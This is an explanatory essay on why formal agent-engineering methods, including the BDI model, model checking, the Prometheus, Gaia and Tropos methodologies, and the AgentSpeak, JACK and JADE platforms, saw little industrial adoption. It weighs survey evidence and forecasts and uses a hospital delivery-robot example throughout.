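# Why formal agent engineering methods stayed niche, and what that predicts for formal AI safety

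## Agents, formal methods and how adoption is measured

Agent-oriented software engineering is the branch of computer science that deals with building agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating precisely what a system must do and proving that it does it. The two fields overlap because people want some proof in advance of how a program that chooses its own actions will behave. Since the 1990s, researchers in both fields have produced many design procedures, programming languages and checking tools, but industry has adopted few of them. Some AI safety researchers now propose to give AI systems mathematical guarantees using methods that descend from this older work, so the reasons for its low adoption matter to them too.

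### A robot and a closed corridor

A hospital, for example, might use a robot to carry parcels. The robot has a map, some sensors and a radio link to the building's control desk. It must never enter a corridor that the desk has closed.

This robot is an agent by the definition that most of the field accepts. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, called this the weak notion of an agent and required four properties: autonomy (the system acts without direct human intervention), social ability (it exchanges messages with other agents or with people), reactivity (it perceives changes and responds in time) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal). On a stronger notion, common among AI researchers, designers also describe or build the system in mental terms such as belief and intention. Such terms can be applied even to a light switch. Wooldridge and Jennings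 repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a switch coherently described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. Nobody needs this description, because people already understand how a switch works.

A multi-agent system is a system of several agents that interact. Six robots in the hospital, a program that runs the lifts and another that assigns jobs would together form one. Their interaction makes new faults possible, such as two robots each waiting for the other to leave the lift.

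The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a design for the inside of such an agent. Rao and Georgeff, who had built an air-traffic management system then under test at Sydney airport, gave the three words plain engineering meanings in *BDI Agents* (1995). Beliefs are the agent's stored information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Desires are its objectives, which can conflict, such as delivering the blood samples by noon and saving the battery. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

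Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent should store its intentions because the world changes while it is computing and acting. A robot that recomputed its best route after every metre would spend its time planning, and each plan might be out of date by the time it was ready. If it instead ran every plan to the end, as an ordinary program does, it would drive into a corridor that had closed a minute earlier. With a stored intention, the agent can carry on by default and reconsider only when something significant happens. The designer decides how firmly the agent commits to a plan. A blindly committed agent discards any update to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the plan, so it would enter the closed corridor. A single-minded agent accepts that the corridor is closed and drops the plan. An open-minded agent also drops the plan when its objectives change, for example because the ward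 has cancelled the order.

### Designing is not proving

People use "formal agent engineering" for two activities that have little in common.

One is design, where an agent-oriented methodology prescribes the steps and diagrams that lead from a customer's wishes to a plan for a system of agents. Arazy and Woo (2002), in *Analysis and design of agent-oriented information systems*, surveyed nineteen such methodologies. Analysis produces a model of the organisation and its work, and design then produces a model of the software. Arazy and Woo compare the design model to an architect's plan, because it fixes the form of the product and leaves the building technique open. For the hospital, an analyst would list roles (courier, dispatcher, corridor warden) and who may tell whom what, and a designer would turn the roles into agents and message formats. The plan might well include a note that couriers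 keep out of closed corridors. Arazy and Woo call such methodologies "a formal approach", where "formal" means orderly and in a fixed notation. A good plan usefully reduces the chance that somebody forgets the rule about corridors, but nothing in the procedure proves that the finished robot obeys it.

The other activity is verification, and here "formal" has its strict sense. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, define formal methods as explicit mathematical models together with sound logical reasoning about critical properties. The work begins with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must do or must never do. In temporal logic, a notation for claims about what holds over time, a first attempt at the corridor rule is

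G ¬(closed ∧ inside)

or, in words, "at every moment, it is not the case that the corridor is closed and the robot is inside". This turns out to be stricter than the rule. If the desk closes the corridor while the robot is halfway along it, the formula is false whatever the robot does next. A version nearer to the rule's wording is

G ((closed ∧ ¬inside) → X ¬inside)

where X means "at the next step": a robot that is outside a closed corridor is still outside one step later. Which formula the hospital needs depends on why it closes corridors. Wet floors and radiation leaks call for different ones.

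Specifying what an agent must achieve is harder than specifying what it must avoid. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, observed that temporal logic makes it easy to write that something "eventually" happens, but that this is often both too weak and too strong. A requirement that a package eventually arrives is too weak because it sets no deadline. It is too strong because a key bridge may be out of use, in which case the package cannot arrive and the system fails the specification despite doing nothing wrong. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), one of the 30 software verification practitioners interviewed named transcribing the user's intent, rather than the proof, as the bottleneck.

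Once engineers have a specification, they can use model checking, in which a program automatically explores all reachable states of a model to see whether the specified property holds. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, recalls being drawn to the field as a student when he described a protocol in a language close to ordinary code, wrote the desired property in logic, gave both to a checker called SPIN, and immediately got back a sequence of steps that broke the property. For the robot, such a sequence might be that the desk closes the corridor, the radio message is late, and the robot enters while its stored belief is still "open". A designer who had checked only that the robot never enters a corridor it *believes* closed would have missed this error.

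The weakness of model checking is that the number of possible states multiplies with each part added to the system. Suppose a robot can be in fifty places, with or without a parcel, believing the corridor open or closed. That makes 200 states, or 400 once the model includes the corridor itself. Five such robots and one corridor make 2 × 200⁵ states, which is 640 billion. Donaldson describes this growth, called state explosion, as a basic limit on automatic methods. Some techniques reduce the number of states, but none removes the problem in general. For programs with unbounded memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

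A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, avoids the enumeration. A person writes a mathematical argument and the software checks every step. For the corridor rule, the argument would be an induction showing that the rule holds at the start and that any action the robots can take from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. One such proof can cover any number of robots on any map, but writing it is laborious, since a proof may run to many times the length of the program. Automated verifiers such as Dafny need less manual work because the programmer annotates the code and a solver searches for the proof. Brugger and colleagues group these verifiers and proof assistants under the name deductive verification.

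All of these techniques prove something about a model and a specification. If the hospital's model leaves out late radio messages, the robot passes.

### Counting the users

Strictly, adoption means that people other than a method's inventors use it in deployed systems. Nobody keeps a register of such use, so researchers have counted other things as proxies.

A list of deployed systems comes closest to measuring adoption, but it is hard to decide what counts as deployed. Wrona, Ganzha and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications*, note that research software typically reaches level 4 or 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, while a business needs 8 or 9. A list that includes prototypes therefore overstates adoption. A list can also understate it, because agent-based systems are not always labelled as such. Wrona and colleagues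 report that some companies offer agent-based products without mentioning agents, that Whitestein Technologies, a firm with an agent-based transport system, gradually played down that side of its products, and that developers may build agent-like designs without knowing it.

Published applications are easier to find. Winikoff checked the application papers from two years of AAMAS, the main conference on agents, for any use of the field's own tools. None of the seven full papers from 2012 used an agent programming language or an agent-oriented methodology. Seven papers is a small sample, though, and reviewers' preferences affect which papers are published. *Assessing Agent Applications* (Balke, Hirsch and Lützenberger, 2013) offered guidelines for authors and reviewers that might help application work gain acceptance in the agent community, which suggests that some of it was struggling to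 do so. Counting mentions instead of papers gives bigger numbers, but mentions mostly reflect what academics write about. Wrona and colleagues searched Google Scholar for works since 2020 and found 3,270 for the agent platform JADE, 572 for SPADE and 347 for Jadex. Jadex had the fewest mentions of the three, yet its main developer, the company Actoron, delivered a control system for a German waste incineration plant in 2017.

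Surveys of practitioners can cover unpublished work if the right people answer. Gleirscher and Marmsoler collected 216 responses about formal methods, the largest such study at the time, through professional groups, mailing lists and personal contacts. They estimated a response rate of 1 to 2 percent. Of the 216 respondents, 180 had already applied formal methods, and the most common motive was private interest. If such a group says it intends to use formal methods more, that is evidence about enthusiasts but only weak evidence about everyone else. Small samples make the problem worse. Dignum and Dignum's *Designing agent systems* (2010) had only 25 replies, mostly from academics. Interviews give more detail but have a similar bias. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues recruited, 17 develop tools that they use, and the researchers warn that this may make the findings too positive. *Applying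 Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) is a useful cross-check because it gives the view of engineers rather than formal methods experts. Both groups ask for tools that are easier to use, which makes that finding more trustworthy.

Industry presence at conferences is the crudest measure. Winikoff, who called his figures rough proxies, found that 7 of the 14 sponsors of AAMAS in 2007 were companies, but none of the 14 sponsors in 2012 were. The decline began in 2008, when companies had other reasons to save money. He also counted 14 people from industry among the 655 registered for the 2012 conference by looking for ".com" or ".co" in their e-mail addresses. He later learned that this method misses firms in countries such as France, where they do not use ".com". Eight of the ten full papers in the 2010 industry track had industry authors. By 2012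 the organisers had renamed it the "innovative applications" track, and only one of its seven full papers had an author from outside academia, from the US Coast Guard. Industry may have lost interest, or the new name may have attracted different papers.

### Small markets

A count of users means little without an estimate of how many projects have the problem that the method solves. Donaldson built a tool called GPUVerify to show that programs for graphics processors contain no data races, and he calls this problem "niche-but-important". A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. The tool handled most programs in real benchmark suites, and a Finnish company, Rightware, found a defect when it used the tool on its own suite. Later, his group and engineers at Google wrote a small formal model of the control-flow rules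 in SPIR-V, an industry-standard format for graphics programs. Few people will ever run that model, but the standard now contains the rules that came out of it, so the model affects anyone who writes a SPIR-V compiler.

Low use can also reflect a poor match between tool and task. Winikoff noticed that the applications at AAMAS, such as scheduling coast guard patrols with game theory, were coordination problems that didn't need agents that reason about goals. The absence of BDI languages from those applications is therefore not evidence of how well the languages work where goals do matter. In 22 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, interviewees named the criticality of the software as a key test of whether verification is useful. If few systems are that critical, a method used on all of them would still appear in only a small share of all software.

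A method fails to gain adoption when its intended users try it and go back to what they had, or never find a reason to try it. Another measure is whether a field met its own forecasts, which were large for agents. Wooldridge and Jennings quoted a consultancy's prediction of an industry worth 3.5 billion dollars by 2000. A later European roadmap allowed at least twenty years for agent systems to mature industrially, and Wrona and colleagues see little change in their acceptance since 2005. Ideas sometimes spread as features of mainstream programming languages and their libraries after the original tools have fallen out of use, but *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) reports no wide uptake of agent engineering in that form either.

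### Technical, economic and cultural barriers

A barrier is technical when the method cannot do the job. The best evidence is a capable, willing and well-funded team that tries and still fails, or a theorem that explains why any team would. GPUVerify is a small example. It examines two threads and approximates the others, so it raises false alarms on programs whose safety depends on values written by other threads. More money would not have changed that. A richer abstraction handled some of these cases but required hand-written annotations.

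An economic barrier exists when a method works but costs more than it saves. If that is the barrier, the method should be used mostly where errors are most expensive, and its use should spread when the price falls. Ten of the 29 interviewees in Brugger and colleagues' analysis weighed cost against benefit when they discussed adoption, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Eight looked to AI to write specifications or proofs, and using it that way would directly test the economic explanation. Figures for the savings are scarcer than complaints about the cost. Winikoff cites a claim that BDI technology raised developer productivity by an average of 350 percent, but treats it with some scepticism because a company made it about its own product and he knew of no later study.

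A barrier is cultural when training, rewards or habits keep people from a method that works and would be worth using. Evidence for such a barrier would be a difference in use between teams with similar problems and budgets but different training or incentives. Testimony is easier to find. Weyns, Helleboogh and Holvoet (2008) blamed agent researchers for putting off mainstream developers by presenting themselves as an isolated community. Donaldson says that academic computer science undervalues building tools, which makes it a risky use of a young researcher's time. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees described engineers who refused to accept automatically generated code into their repository because it looked horrible.

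Many complaints fit more than one heading. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, which could mean that the tools are too opaque, that training costs too much or that universities do not teach the subject. Asking what change would remove an obstacle helps to classify it. Suppose the hospital revises its robots' route planner every week and the proof of the corridor rule keeps breaking. The barrier is technical if the proof breaks because the solver behaves erratically after harmless edits, since a better solver would fix that. It is economic if the revisions really do invalidate the proof and each repair takes longer than the revision that caused it. It is cultural if the repair is quick but the only person who learned to do it has left.

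## Design methodologies for agent systems: Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus

Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus are among the best-known agent-oriented methodologies. They appeared around the turn of the century, when agents had a reputation for being hard to develop. Winikoff recalls that in the early 2000s even advanced students found the BDI model difficult and, with no textbooks, had to learn from brief research papers.

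The methodologies were meant to make agent development teachable. In *Prometheus*, Padgham and Winikoff presented their methodology as detailed and complete from start to end. They had worked on it for several years with Agent Oriented Software, a company that sells an agent platform, and had taught it in university courses and industry workshops.

### Parcel delivery in Prometheus

Suppose a team uses Prometheus to design the hospital's parcel robots. The work has three phases: system specification, architectural design and detailed design.

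During system specification the team describes what the system should do, without yet deciding how many agents it will contain. It draws a goal diagram with "deliver every parcel on time" at the top and goals such as "choose a robot for each job", "find an open route" and "warn the ward about delays" underneath. It lists percepts (information that reaches the system, such as a ward's request or a closure notice from the control desk) and actions, such as driving off or messaging a ward. Then it groups related goals into functionalities (job allocation, navigation, closure tracking, ward notification) and fills in a short text form for each. Finally, it writes scenarios as sequences of steps. In one, a ward asks for blood samples to go to the laboratory, the system picks robot 3, the desk closes the corridor ahead of it, the robot finds another route, and the ward gets a message that the samples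 will be late.

In architectural design, the team decides which agents to have. A data coupling diagram shows which functionalities read or write which data. Navigation and closure tracking both need the map of open corridors, so the team might combine them in a courier agent and put one on each robot. Job allocation needs the list of jobs and the robots' positions, which suggests a separate dispatcher. An agent acquaintance diagram shows which agents exchange messages. If every agent has to exchange messages with every other, the team may want to regroup the functionalities. The team draws a protocol for each conversation, such as one in which the dispatcher offers a job and the courier accepts or refuses. A system overview diagram puts all of this on one page.

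Detailed design covers the inside of each agent. The courier's agent overview diagram shows its plans, the events that trigger them and the data they use. The event "corridor closed" might trigger "find another route" if the robot is outside the corridor and "leave by the nearest end" if it is inside. A designer who has drawn only the rerouting plan has a fair chance of noticing from the diagram that no plan covers a robot already in the corridor. The diagrams help less with a closure message that arrives late, because designers don't work through the possible orders of events as a model checker would.

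According to Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, in *Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies*, the Prometheus Design Tool can export a design to a project for JACK, Agent Oriented Software's platform. No tool does the reverse, so if a programmer later changes the code, somebody has to update the diagrams by hand or leave them wrong.

### How Gaia and Tropos differ

Gaia treats the system as an organisation. The analyst describes its environment, roles, interactions and organisational rules, mostly in tables and structured text. At the hospital, "courier" and "dispatcher" would be roles, and the ban on entering closed corridors would be an organisational rule that applies to the whole system. The designer then decides on the organisation's structure, assigns roles to agents and lists the services each agent provides. Gaia ends at this stage, with no guidance on programming,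 and it has no tools of its own. Later methodologies nevertheless borrowed many of its concepts.

Tropos begins earlier, with the people the system will affect. Its first diagrams show actors, such as nurses and laboratory staff, and what each depends on the others for. The analyst then adds the delivery system as another actor and assigns some of those dependencies to it. Studying the dependencies first could change the project. If the laboratory depends on the ward for fresh samples, a refrigerator on the ward might serve it better than faster robots. Tropos takes its notation from i*, an existing language for modelling goals and dependencies. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández credit Tropos with becoming a reference for requirements modelling in mainstream software engineering. Programmers have to turn Tropos designs into code by hand.

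The table draws on the inventory by Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, who divide the software life cycle into nine phases, from the first feasibility check to retirement.

| | Gaia | Tropos | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Roles and rules of an organisation | Goals and dependencies of the people involved | Goals, percepts and actions of the system |
| Typical documents | Role model, interaction model, services model | Actor diagram, rationale diagram, UML diagrams | Goal diagram, scenarios, agent overview diagram |
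| Route to code | None | Manual, with guidelines | Partly automatic, for JACK |
| Testing | None | Tests derived from goals | Automatically generated tests |
| Phases covered, of nine | 2 | 4 | 5 |

### The adoption record

Nobody seems to have measured how many companies design software this way. The closest source is the 2008 survey by Dignum and Dignum, which received 25 replies, 21 of them from academics. Winikoff broke the replies down by methodology. Fourteen projects used none, two used Gaia and two used O-MaSE, while Prometheus, OperA and INGENIAS had one project each. Four respondents did not say which methodology they had used, and nobody named Tropos.

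With so few replies, a one-project difference between methodologies means nothing. The overall rate of methodology use is more informative, because the sample probably overstates it. People who answer a survey about agent systems are more likely than other developers to have heard of Gaia or Prometheus, yet most respondents used no methodology. Dignum and Dignum also found that developers build few agent systems for industry.

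Winikoff's check of application papers at AAMAS supports the same conclusion. He found no methodologies in the full papers from 2012 and only limited use of them in 2010. The conference's loss of industry sponsors between 2007 and 2012 is weaker evidence, partly because the decline was uneven, with five, two, four and two companies sponsoring it from 2008 to 2011. A company can also stop sponsoring a conference and keep using what it learned there, or sponsor one without ever using a methodology such as Gaia.

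Winikoff mentioned that Jörg Müller, an organiser of the field's workshop on agent-oriented software engineering, was running a similar survey, which turned out to be much larger. Müller and a co-author collected 152 applications, partly through a call for nominations on agent mailing lists and partly from AAMAS papers. Wrona and colleagues report that 46 of these were mature, at technology readiness level 8 or 9. Companies or government bodies working without academics built 47 of the 152, and 26 of those were mature. Academics working alone built 43, and four of those were mature.

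The 46 mature applications include some that their owners had already retired, and developers or owners confirmed the status of only about three-quarters of the 46. Respondents returned fact sheets for 89 of the 152 applications, and some of those 89 were prototypes. Wrona and colleagues misread this figure when they write that only 89 applications were confirmed as active.

Müller's survey shows that working agent systems existed, especially in telecommunications, logistics and manufacturing. It cannot give a rate of adoption, because nobody counted the projects where developers considered agents and chose something else. It recorded the programming languages and platforms that developers used but not their design methodologies, so the 46 successes it reports cannot count as evidence for Gaia, Tropos or Prometheus.

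### Forecasts based on object orientation

One explanation for the low numbers is that new ways of programming take decades to spread. The usual comparison is object-oriented programming, which organises a program as objects that combine data with operations on it. DeLoach (2009), in *Moving multi-agent systems from research to practice*, noted that the first object-oriented languages, Simula and Smalltalk, date from 1967 and 1972, but the approach became mainstream only in the 1990s. Agent research began to attract wide attention in the early 1990s, so DeLoach, who created the MaSE methodology and its successor O-MaSE, thought it might be premature to expect much industrial use by 2009.

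By his dates, objects took 20 to 30 years to become mainstream. Agents on the same schedule would have become mainstream roughly between the early 2010s and the early 2020s.

Wrona and colleagues summarise the roadmap from AgentLink, a network funded by the European Commission to promote agent technology, as allowing agents at least 20 years to mature. The roadmap itself, *Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and colleagues, 2005), gave a more optimistic short-term forecast. Luck and colleagues assumed that 75 percent of organisations that develop software would eventually adopt object technology. They set the ceiling for agents at 35 percent because agents suit fewer problems, kept the growth rate the same and moved the starting date from 1962 to 1985. On these assumptions, 12 percent of organisations would have adopted agents by 2010, and adoption would accelerate until the middle of 2014.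 A panel of 23 experts, 18 of them from industry, also expected mainstream deployment from about 2010.

These numbers had little evidence behind them. The 35 percent was an assumption, and seven of the 18 industrial panellists worked for smaller companies that specialised in agents. Luck and colleagues described the roadmap as one possible path rather than a prediction, and said that agents would match the growth of objects only if the field overcame its obstacles, including the lack of standards and methodologies.

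The forecast was far too high. Twelve percent of the organisations that develop software would have been thousands at least. Müller's survey, run two years after the target date, found 46 mature applications. It surely missed some, but hardly enough to close the gap. The longer allowance of 20 years ran out in 2025. In 2024 Wrona and colleagues judged that industry's interest in agents had declined. Programs called agents are common now, but developers build them on large language models and have taken little from these methodologies.

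Ordinary delay would have produced slow growth, so it does not easily explain a decline in interest. Luck and colleagues had themselves given reasons to doubt the parallel with object orientation, and these were a better guide to what followed than the curve was. Object orientation arrived when computing was a young industry with few established practices to displace. By 2005 a new approach had to fit in with many existing standards, tools and corporate plans, and software development had already improved so much that further advances offered smaller gains.

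### Notation, tools and missing phases

DeLoach blamed the methodologies for part of the problem. He thought experienced agent researchers would struggle to agree on what a role, a plan or an organisation is, whereas most computer science students can define a class. Each methodology also had its own notation, so a practitioner who wanted to compare several had to learn a new notation for each. When DeLoach, Padgham and Winikoff redrew the models of O-MaSE and Prometheus in a common notation, they found it much easier to see how similar the two were.

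A simulation built for AgentLink gives this argument some support. *Technology Diffusion* (McKean, Shorter and colleagues, 2007) describes a model in which companies decide each round whether to move towards adopting agents. In an industry of unconnected firms, full adoption took an average of 67 rounds with no technical standard, 48 with two competing standards and 27 with one. But every run continued until all the companies had adopted, so the model could show only how a standard affects the speed of adoption, not whether companies would adopt agents at all. No one had calibrated the model against real market data, either.

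The history of object-oriented programming suggests that the lack of a common notation slows adoption but doesn't prevent it. In the roadmap's chronology, the object-oriented language C++ dates from 1983 and UML, the common notation for object-oriented design, from 1994, so programmers could use C++ for about a decade before they had a shared way to draw their designs. DeLoach himself warned that standardising agent concepts too early could stifle promising research.

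Immature tools were the most frequent complaint. Luck and colleagues called the lack of mature methodologies a fundamental obstacle in 2005, and *The Eleventh International Workshop on Agent Oriented Software Engineering* (2010) still named inadequate software engineering support as a limit on industrial use. Two years later Winikoff declared that the field had overcome this obstacle. It now had well-developed methodologies, a series of textbooks and mature tools, yet hardly anyone outside the field used them. If he was right, immaturity cannot have been the main barrier. However, he had helped develop Prometheus, and companies may have judged maturity by a different standard.

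Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández argued in 2015 that the field had failed to recognise what kind of methods industry demands. Most methodologies concentrated on requirements, design and implementation. Support for testing was recent, and support for installation and maintenance was rarer still. A hospital that buys parcel robots will spend far longer maintaining the software than designing it, so a method that doesn't cover maintenance leaves out much of the work.

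They inferred industry's demands from engineering standards and a handbook rather than by asking companies, which weakens their analysis. They also found that INGENIAS, a methodology Gómez-Sanz helped develop, covers seven of the nine phases. If coverage were decisive, INGENIAS should have attracted more users than Gaia, which covers two. In the Dignum survey, one project used INGENIAS and two used Gaia, although the survey is tiny and predates several additions to INGENIAS.

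Wrona and colleagues asked 30 developers from five large IT companies to rank what matters when choosing an open-source framework. About 86 percent put the state of maintenance in their top three, and 56 percent included support for package management (the automatic installation and updating of software components). The researchers then compared these priorities with what agent platforms offered and found that the platforms were not mature enough in any area. They were weakest in automated testing and deployment.

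This makes it easier to understand why a company would hesitate, but it does not show that the gaps caused the low adoption. The study is about the platforms on which a finished design runs, and the developers ranked general criteria rather than reporting that they had tried agents and given up. Low adoption may also have caused the gaps. Wrona and colleagues describe a circle in which research software has few industrial users, so its developers have little reason to bring it up to industrial standards. In a 2015 survey that they cite, however, 68 percent of respondents, most of them academics, thought industrial agents were mature enough for production.

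DeLoach's more damaging point was that for every successful multi-agent system, one could imagine a design without agents that suited the task equally well. The hospital's dispatcher and couriers could be ordinary programs that exchange messages, which most programmers would know how to build. He called the failure to produce examples with significant benefits, such as lower costs or greater reliability, "the bottom line". Luck and colleagues acknowledged that multi-agent systems cost more to develop than conventional ones because supporting methods and tools were lacking.

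This points to an economic barrier, which accounts for more of the record than the other explanations. It explains why companies turned to simpler alternatives, such as systems built from services, even as the agent tools improved. It also fits the Dignum survey, where the researchers were already convinced of the value of agents but still mostly worked without a methodology. The evidence is still indirect. A proper test would have comparable teams build the same system, some with Prometheus and some without, and then maintain it for a few years.

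### Winikoff's advice to stop

In 2012 Winikoff told a seminar of agent engineering researchers: "Stop designing (new?) programming languages and methodologies." He called this his most controversial recommendation. People were hardly using the existing methodologies, so he wanted researchers to work on other problems, including how to gain assurance that agent systems behave acceptably.

He also wanted better ways to design how agents interact. Methodologies usually specify a fixed protocol of messages, which can prevent agents from using the flexibility that was the reason for having them. If the hospital's protocol allows a courier only to accept or refuse a job, two robots that meet in a corridor cannot agree to swap parcels, even when swapping would save both a trip. Winikoff compared explicit message passing to the old "goto" statement, which makes a program jump from one place to another,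 and argued that designers needed something at a higher level.

He also urged the field to re-engage with industry and to encourage companies to measure both the benefits and the costs of agents. There is little sign that this happened. According to Wrona and colleagues, by 2024 papers at AAMAS used agents mostly as a tool for research in other scientific fields, and the proceedings of the workshop on engineering multi-agent systems no longer dealt explicitly with software engineering.

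## Programming languages and platforms for agents: AgentSpeak, JACK and JADE

A methodology such as Prometheus produces a design that somebody still has to program. Researchers developed agent programming languages to shorten that step. Their basic constructs are beliefs, goals and plans, so a plan in the design can become a plan in the program. Most of the languages follow the BDI model. Each has an interpreter that runs the program and repeatedly chooses which plan to carry out next.

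### The BDI cycle

In a simplified form of AgentSpeak, perhaps the best-known BDI language, part of a hospital courier's program might look like this:

```
open(corridor).
working(lift).

P1:  +!deliver(Parcel, Place)         <- !reach(Place); unload(Parcel).
P2:  +!reach(Place) : open(corridor)  <- drive(corridor); dock(Place).
P3:  +!reach(Place) : working(lift)   <- ride(lift); dock(Place).
```

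The first two lines are beliefs and the other three are plans. A plan starts with its trigger, the event it responds to. The symbol "+!" marks the arrival of a new goal. The context condition follows the colon and must be true according to the robot's beliefs before the interpreter can use the plan. P1 has no context condition, so it is always usable. The steps follow the arrow. Each step is either an action, such as driving through the corridor, or a subgoal, marked "!", which requires the interpreter to find another plan.

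*Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes the interpreter's work as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Suppose the dispatcher asks the robot to take blood samples to the laboratory. The interpreter records the new goal as an event and collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. It then narrows these to the applicable plans, whose context condition currently holds, and commits to one, which becomes an intention. Finally, it carries out one step of one intention and starts the next cycle. If that step is a subgoal, the interpreter puts the plan for the subgoal on top of the plan that needed it, so an intention is a stack of unfinished plans.

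In this run, the control desk has just closed the corridor and locked its doors, but the radio message is late, so the robot's stored belief is still that the corridor is "open".

| Cycle | Event | Relevant plans | Applicable plans | Intention, top plan first | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: deliver samples to lab | P1 | P1 | P1 | Post subgoal: reach lab |
| 2 | New goal: reach lab | P2, P3 | P2, P3 | P2, P1 | Drive through corridor (fails) |
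| 3 | P2 has failed | P2, P3 | P3 (P2 already tried) | P3, P1 | Ride lift |
| 4 | None | | | P3, P1 | Dock at lab |
| 5 | None | | | P1 | Unload samples |

After the failure, the interpreter discards P2 and keeps P1. P1 still requires the robot to reach the laboratory, so the interpreter tries the other plan for that subgoal. If the lift had been out of order too, the failure would have passed up to the delivery goal. The program has only one plan for deliveries, so the robot would have abandoned the delivery.

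The programmer never wrote "if the corridor fails, take the lift". The interpreter also waits to choose a route until the robot needs one, so it uses the latest beliefs about corridors and lifts. Bordini and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to circumstances is more awkward to code in a mainstream language and that the resulting program is harder to maintain.

### PRS, Jason and JACK

The cycle goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. PRS was a rich and complicated language with maintenance goals, such as keeping the battery above 20 percent, and a meta-level, where programmers could write plans for choosing between plans. Anand Rao's AgentSpeak, published in 1996, left out both. The smaller language had a precise operational semantics, a mathematical definition of what each step of a program does. PRS had no formal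 semantics until shortly before 2020, and that semantics covered only part of the language.

AgentSpeak began as an abstract language with no software to run it. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner developed an interpreter, Jason, which Hübner says first came out in January 2004. It is free, and its developers still maintain it. The release notes of Jason (2024) run to version 3.3, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded new code in December 2025. The index also listed 238 stars, or user bookmarks, for Jason on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with tens of thousands for popular programming tools.

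Agent Oriented Software, a Melbourne company, built JACK by adding plans and belief stores to Java, and sold it with a graphical plan editor. *A Survey of Programming Languages and Platforms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Bordini, Braubach and colleagues, 2006) noted that JACK's language had no formal semantics but had extensive documentation and a variety of industrial uses. Most of the other languages it surveyed had not yet been used in a large industrial application.

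JACK kept this lead. In *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, Brian Logan of the University of Nottingham, who works on agent languages, reports that only 10 percent of the mature applications in Müller's survey clearly used a BDI platform, all of them JACK. For some applications the platform was unknown, so the true share may be higher. The company, now AOS Group, still sells JACK, but its *Software Agent Platforms* presents a newer BDI platform, C-BDI, as the basis of all its products. AOS Group planned to use C-BDI's initial release in a system of sensor-carrying vehicles that would help protect air bases for the Royal Australian Air Force.

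JACK, the BDI language with the most commercial use, had no formal semantics. This suggests that few customers insisted on one. It doesn't show that a formal semantics put customers off, because JACK's vendor, manuals and familiar base in Java could also explain its use.

### JADE and the FIPA standard

JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, lets agents on many computers find each other and exchange messages. A JADE agent need not have beliefs or goals. The programmer writes its behaviours in Java, and JADE delivers its messages wherever the recipient is running. Programmers who also want BDI reasoning can add Jadex, which runs on top of platforms such as JADE.

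JADE's developers built it to test a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Bergenti, Caire and colleagues recount in *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (2020) that companies founded FIPA in 1996 so that agents from different vendors could work together, and that it grew to more than 60 members from 20 countries. FIPA's message format separates a message's purpose, called the performative, from its content. In FIPA's contract-net protocol, a hospital dispatcher with a parcel to move would send every courier a call for proposals. Each courier would reply with a proposal, such as an arrival time, or a refusal, and the dispatcher would accept the best offer. A courier from another manufacturer could take part because it would recognise the performatives. The two manufacturers would still have to agree on what "urgent" or "laboratory"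 means, since FIPA let each message name a shared vocabulary but did not prescribe one.

Bellifemine, Poggi and Rimassa (2001), three of JADE's developers, wrote that agent technologies would not become widespread until there were interoperability standards and adequate development environments. Both arrived, at least in part. JADE became the usual implementation of FIPA's specifications, and more than 75 percent of the active platforms in Agentcities.NET, a worldwide test network with European funding, ran on it. Bellifemine, Bergenti and colleagues (2005), in *Jade*, counted more than two thousand active members in JADE's user group. That year FIPA stopped being an independent foundation and became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society. Agents did not become widespread in the following decade, so the lack of a standard cannot have been the only obstacle.

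The most impressive JADE system ran at Telecom Italia, where engineers used it to manage the lines to more than 4 million broadband modems. The lines generated an average of 300 events a second, and Bergenti and colleagues report more than a decade of daily use. This is good evidence that an agent platform can do demanding work, but weaker evidence of adoption, because Telecom Italia had developed JADE together with the University of Parma. The company also had unusual reasons to build its own system. Solutions designed for simpler networks were insufficient for the many layers its network had accumulated over the years, and it wanted to keep knowledge of the network in-house.

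Bergenti and colleagues also acknowledge that students at Parma have found JADE difficult to learn. They blame its growing complexity and its dependence on Java, and propose a simpler language, Jadescript, for writing JADE agents. The original team has stopped work on JADE. According to the project page, Telecom Italia's developers took it as far as version 4.5, and the current contributors are two academics in France. EnFlex.IT publishes its own modified version.

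### The 350 percent claim

The strongest commercial claim for BDI languages is the average productivity gain of 350 percent that Winikoff treated with scepticism. Steve Benfield, Jim Hendrickson and Daniel Galanti made the claim at the AAMAS conference in 2006, on behalf of the company whose product they were describing. The claim covered a wide range of complex business applications and assumed that developers used BDI technology within an enterprise-level architecture. For Java coding alone, they claimed a gain of over 500 percent. Taken literally, the average means a team could finish in ten weeks what used to take 45.

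The wording does not show how much of the gain came from BDI and how much from the rest of the architecture. A company that bought ready-made business components might save a lot of time even if the components had no beliefs or goals.

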